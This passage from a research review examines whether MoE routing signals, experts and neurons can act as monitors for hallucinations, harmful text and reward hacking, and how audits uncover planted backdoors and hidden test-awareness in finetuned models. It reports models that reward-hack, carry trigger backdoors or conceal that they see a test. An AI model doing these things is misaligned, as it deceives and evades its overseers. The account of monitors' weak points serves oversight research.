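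This result is a difference in averages over 16 passages, so a monitor can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect. Shuffled text is also easy to detect without looking at the router, because the model's prediction error on it is very high. Most of the inputs that worry people who monitor models are fluent.

*Variational Routing* (2026) uses a more realistic test, in which the model has to distinguish the kind of science questions it was trained on from a similar set of questions, and from questions about medicine and law. The paper compares the entropy of the router's softmax values, which is high when the values are spread evenly, with signals from modified routers that estimate their own uncertainty. It reports that the modified routers improve detection. If so, a monitor that uses only an ordinary router's confidence misses useful information, but getting that information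 requires changing the model.

### Detecting false answers

The most detailed test of routing as a warning signal concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) had OLMoE and Gemma 4 answer questions about the news. A second language model compared each answer with reference evidence and marked the false parts. The researchers then trained a classifier, InnerExpert, to find those parts from signals inside the model that gave the answer. Some signals come from routing, such as the router's entropy, how evenly the answer has used the experts so far, and how much the chosen experts' outputs agree. Others exist in any transformer.

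They tested it on 365 later news questions and 200 questions from each of four other collections. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer (or token) scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal | OLMoE, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma 4, answers | Gemma 4, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
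| Evenness of expert use (entropy) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.17 | – | 0.61 | – |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without routing signals | 0.85 | – | 0.90 | – |
| InnerExpert | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Router entropy barely distinguishes false answers from correct ones in OLMoE. In Gemma 4, false answers usually had lower entropy than correct ones, the opposite of the expected pattern. Treating low entropy as the warning sign would score 0.67 on Gemma 4 but do worse than chance on OLMoE. A monitor would therefore have to learn from labelled examples what each routing signal means in each model.

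InnerExpert did well by combining the signals. But HaluNet did nearly as well without any routing signals, so routing signals help at most modestly in judging whole answers. InnerExpert has a clearer advantage in locating the false part of an answer, though with an AUROC of 0.75 it still ranks a false token below a correct one a quarter of the time. The best single signals for this task scored 0.68 on OLMoE and 0.63 on Gemma 4, and both measured how evenly the answer had used the experts.

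The perplexity row gives a reason to be cautious about the test. Its score of 0.17 is far from chance and becomes 0.83 when reversed, so perplexity alone separates OLMoE's false answers from its correct ones almost as well as HaluNet does. The false answers had much lower perplexity, meaning the model predicted their words more easily. This may be because they were longer, since long answers contain many easily predicted words. Length could also affect the measures of expert use, which accumulate over the answer. OLMoE uses only eight experts in a layer for the first token, but it can use many more over a longer answer. If false answers do tend to be longer, a monitor could get part of the same signal by counting words.

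Using the full set of signals also takes considerable computation. InnerExpert needs the output of every chosen expert as well as the list of chosen experts, and generating text with it takes about three times as long as normal. HaluNet needs much less computation.

There is also a more basic reason to doubt routing as a sign of trouble in difficult reasoning. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the router's choice for each token with other sets of experts that would have used the same amount of computation. They scored each set by the probability it gave to the next token in a correct solution. The router's preferences matched these scores well on tokens where the model was confident, but were almost no help in predicting which experts would do best on the uncertain tokens that decide hard problems. This happens because training measures the error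 only for the experts the router chose. An odd choice of experts at a difficult step may therefore mean very little. It could still reflect what the text is about, because the study measured only whether the choice was good.

### How precise can one expert be?

Load balancing puts a limit on single experts as alarms. Suppose an expert processes 12.5% of tokens, as each OLMoE expert would with perfect balance, and the behaviour of interest occurs in 0.1% of tokens. Out of 100,000 tokens, the expert processes 12,500, and only 100 involve the behaviour. Even if the expert processes all 100, only 0.8% of its activations are hits. In general,

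precision ≤ (share of tokens with the behaviour) / (share of tokens the expert processes)

as long as the behaviour is rarer than the expert's use. No amount of specialization gets around this limit.

The limit rises as the share of experts active per token falls. Gemma 4 uses 8 of 128 experts, not counting a shared one, so its limit is 1.6%. Ternovtsii and Bilak's single-neuron experts, with up to 12 of 1,024 used per layer, would have a limit of about 8.5%. With perfect balancing, a layer that uses eight experts per token would need 8,000 experts in total for each to be active as rarely as the behaviour occurs. Developers can also exempt part of a network from balancing by reserving it for chosen examples, as gradient routing does.

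Combining experts from different layers is more practical. Suppose several experts each process 12.5% of all tokens but 80% of the tokens with the behaviour, and that the model's use of one expert is otherwise independent of its use of the others. The alarm sounds only when the model uses all of them on the same token.

| Experts required | Hits, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 | Precision |
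|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 12,420 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 64 | 1,544 | 4% |
| 3 | 51 | 192 | 21% |
| 4 | 41 | 24 | 63% |

Precision rises quickly as experts are added, but the alarm with four experts misses 59 of the 100 cases. Assuming independence also probably overstates precision, because similar hidden states tend to use similar experts, so a harmless token that sets off the first expert is more likely to set off the others. If each added expert removed only half of the remaining false alarms, the alarm with four experts would still produce about 1,550 false alarms, and precision would be under 3%.

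A monitor can also combine evidence over time. Suppose the behaviour lasts for a whole response of 400 tokens, and an expert's use doubles from 12.5% to 25% during it. An ordinary response would use the expert about 50 times, with a typical deviation of about 7 if the tokens were independent, while the suspicious response would use it about 100 times. The difference is clear even though no single token is enough to identify the behaviour. Real deviations are larger because neighbouring tokens are related, and a change of subject could also raise the expert's use. Qiu and colleagues found experts that processed more than 20% of mathematics tokens, so a question about algebra might trigger this kind of alarm.

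Some security researchers deliberately combine signals, though they use activation patterns rather than experts. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes their method, GAVEL, which looks for small elements such as "create content" and "personal information" and joins them with logical rules. One such rule might detect phishing. Each element is common and harmless alone, so only the combination can be specific enough to act on.

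### Choosing which experts to watch

Someone monitoring a model for a behaviour has to know which experts are active when it occurs, and these vary by model. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found that Mixtral routes harmful and harmless prompts similarly. Most experts handle both kinds, and the differences are small and spread across the network. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found the difference concentrated in fewer experts in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, so in models with many small experts, some safety behaviour may depend on only a few of them. Even in these models, a monitor has to keep tracking the experts during the response, because those used on the prompt poorly predict those used later.

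The experts that a model uses most for a task may not be essential to it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". For each kind of fact, they blocked the ten experts that the router selected most often. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the right answer is the model's first choice, ½ when it is second, ⅓ when third, and so on.

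| Kind of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE, before | After | OLMoE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's birthplace | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| A country's capital | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| A country's language | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| The colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| The category of an object | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Li and colleagues report a 43% drop on geography for Qwen1.5-MoE, measured on capitals. Their abstract also gives a 76% drop for OLMoE, but in their detailed results, OLMoE's score on capitals fell to 0.76, a drop of 24%, and its score on languages fell by 29%.

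They conclude that geography depends on concentrated expertise while knowledge about objects is spread more widely. The table supports this only weakly, because Qwen1.5-MoE lost almost nothing on languages, which also count as geography, and OLMoE's largest loss was on the colours of fruit.

The table is better evidence that a model can still perform a function when the experts credited with it are blocked. With ten of its 1,024 experts blocked, OLMoE still ranked the right capital first on at least half of the prompts. Blocking only the expert it used most for capitals didn't change the score. So if that expert is inactive, a monitor can't conclude that the model isn't recalling a capital. The expert's activity isn't specific to capitals, because it was also the expert OLMoE used most for birthplaces and one of the top five for languages.

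### Neurons as detectors

Load balancing applies to experts but not to the neurons inside them, so a neuron can be active as rarely as the feature it represents. A neuron that is strongly active on 0.1% of tokens could in principle be a precise detector of something equally rare, though dense models also have such neurons.

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested how well neurons in open models detect harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, based on the passages that activate them, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words the neurons promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

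This is about what one would hope for from a legible unit. Keyword search only matches words, while a neuron's activation also depends on how the model has processed the context. The classifiers benefit from examples, but someone looking for a new kind of misbehaviour may not have any, and can start with a neuron that has a reliable description. Finding every relevant neuron could be harder in larger models, because inneratom-ai found that they rely on more neurons per token.

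When there are examples to learn from, the best detectors usually combine many neurons or ignore the boundaries between them. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, introduces SIREN, which uses probes to find safety-related neurons across a model's layers and trains a detector on all of them together. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) instead uses a single direction in the model's activations to detect reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating). The researchers found the direction by comparing average activations on simple synthetic examples of code, and their probes caught cases that a monitor of the model's written reasoning missed. The direction doesn't have to line up with any neuron or expert, so the method doesn't depend on the model having distinct units.

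Trained detectors also raise false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that contain alarming words. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On a second collection of prompts, by different authors, their AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84, and they flagged 29–42% of the safe prompts that sounded harmful. Few ordinary prompts sound so alarming, so the false-alarm rate in normal use should be lower. But even a low rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If a detector catches every instance of a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of tokens, but also flags 1% of the other tokens, only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

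Signals from inside the model may also add little to what its behaviour already shows. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares internal monitors with the model's behaviour at the same rate of false alarms and finds that the monitors do no better. This is the right comparison for any proposed alarm, and the studies of routing would be more useful if they included it.

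### Auditing a finetuned model

Neurons may be more useful for finding out how a model has changed. After finetuning (further training for a particular purpose), an auditor can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models in which researchers had deliberately planted hidden problems, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The comparison helped to find the neurons behind the new behaviour, and they built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. This works because a neuron keeps its place in the network, and often its function, through finetuning, so an auditor can reuse the original model's labels. That isn't possible between models trained separately.

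They also examined models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped show how. As with the blocked experts, poor performance or an inactive unit is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Auditors also have alternatives that don't rely on units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation vector into a written description and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. In an automated test, agents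 with access to the descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without access. The method requires training two extra copies of the model, while neurons are available without extra training.

So far, most controlled tests of either method have used models that researchers altered on purpose. Narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so problems that arise by accident during ordinary training may be harder to find.
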